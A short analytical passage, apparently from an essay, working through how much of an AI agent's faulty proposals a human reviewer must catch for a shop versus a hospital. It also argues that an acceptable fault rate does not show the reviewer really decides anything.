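Suppose 1% of proposals are faulty. A shop that can tolerate 0.5% getting through needs a reviewer who catches at least half of the faults, while a hospital that can tolerate only 0.05% needs one who catches at least 95%. A reviewer who catches 60% would be good enough for the shop but not for the hospital, even with the same agent and the same role. Both organisations can act on the result without first settling where tool use ends in general.

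The formula also has a limit, because an acceptable fault rate is no evidence that the reviewer decides anything. If the agent improves until only 0.04% of its proposals are faulty, both organisations could meet their targets with a reviewer who catches nothing. They might reasonably remove the approval step, but an organisation that kept the step only to name a person as the decision-maker would be misdescribing how it makes decisions.
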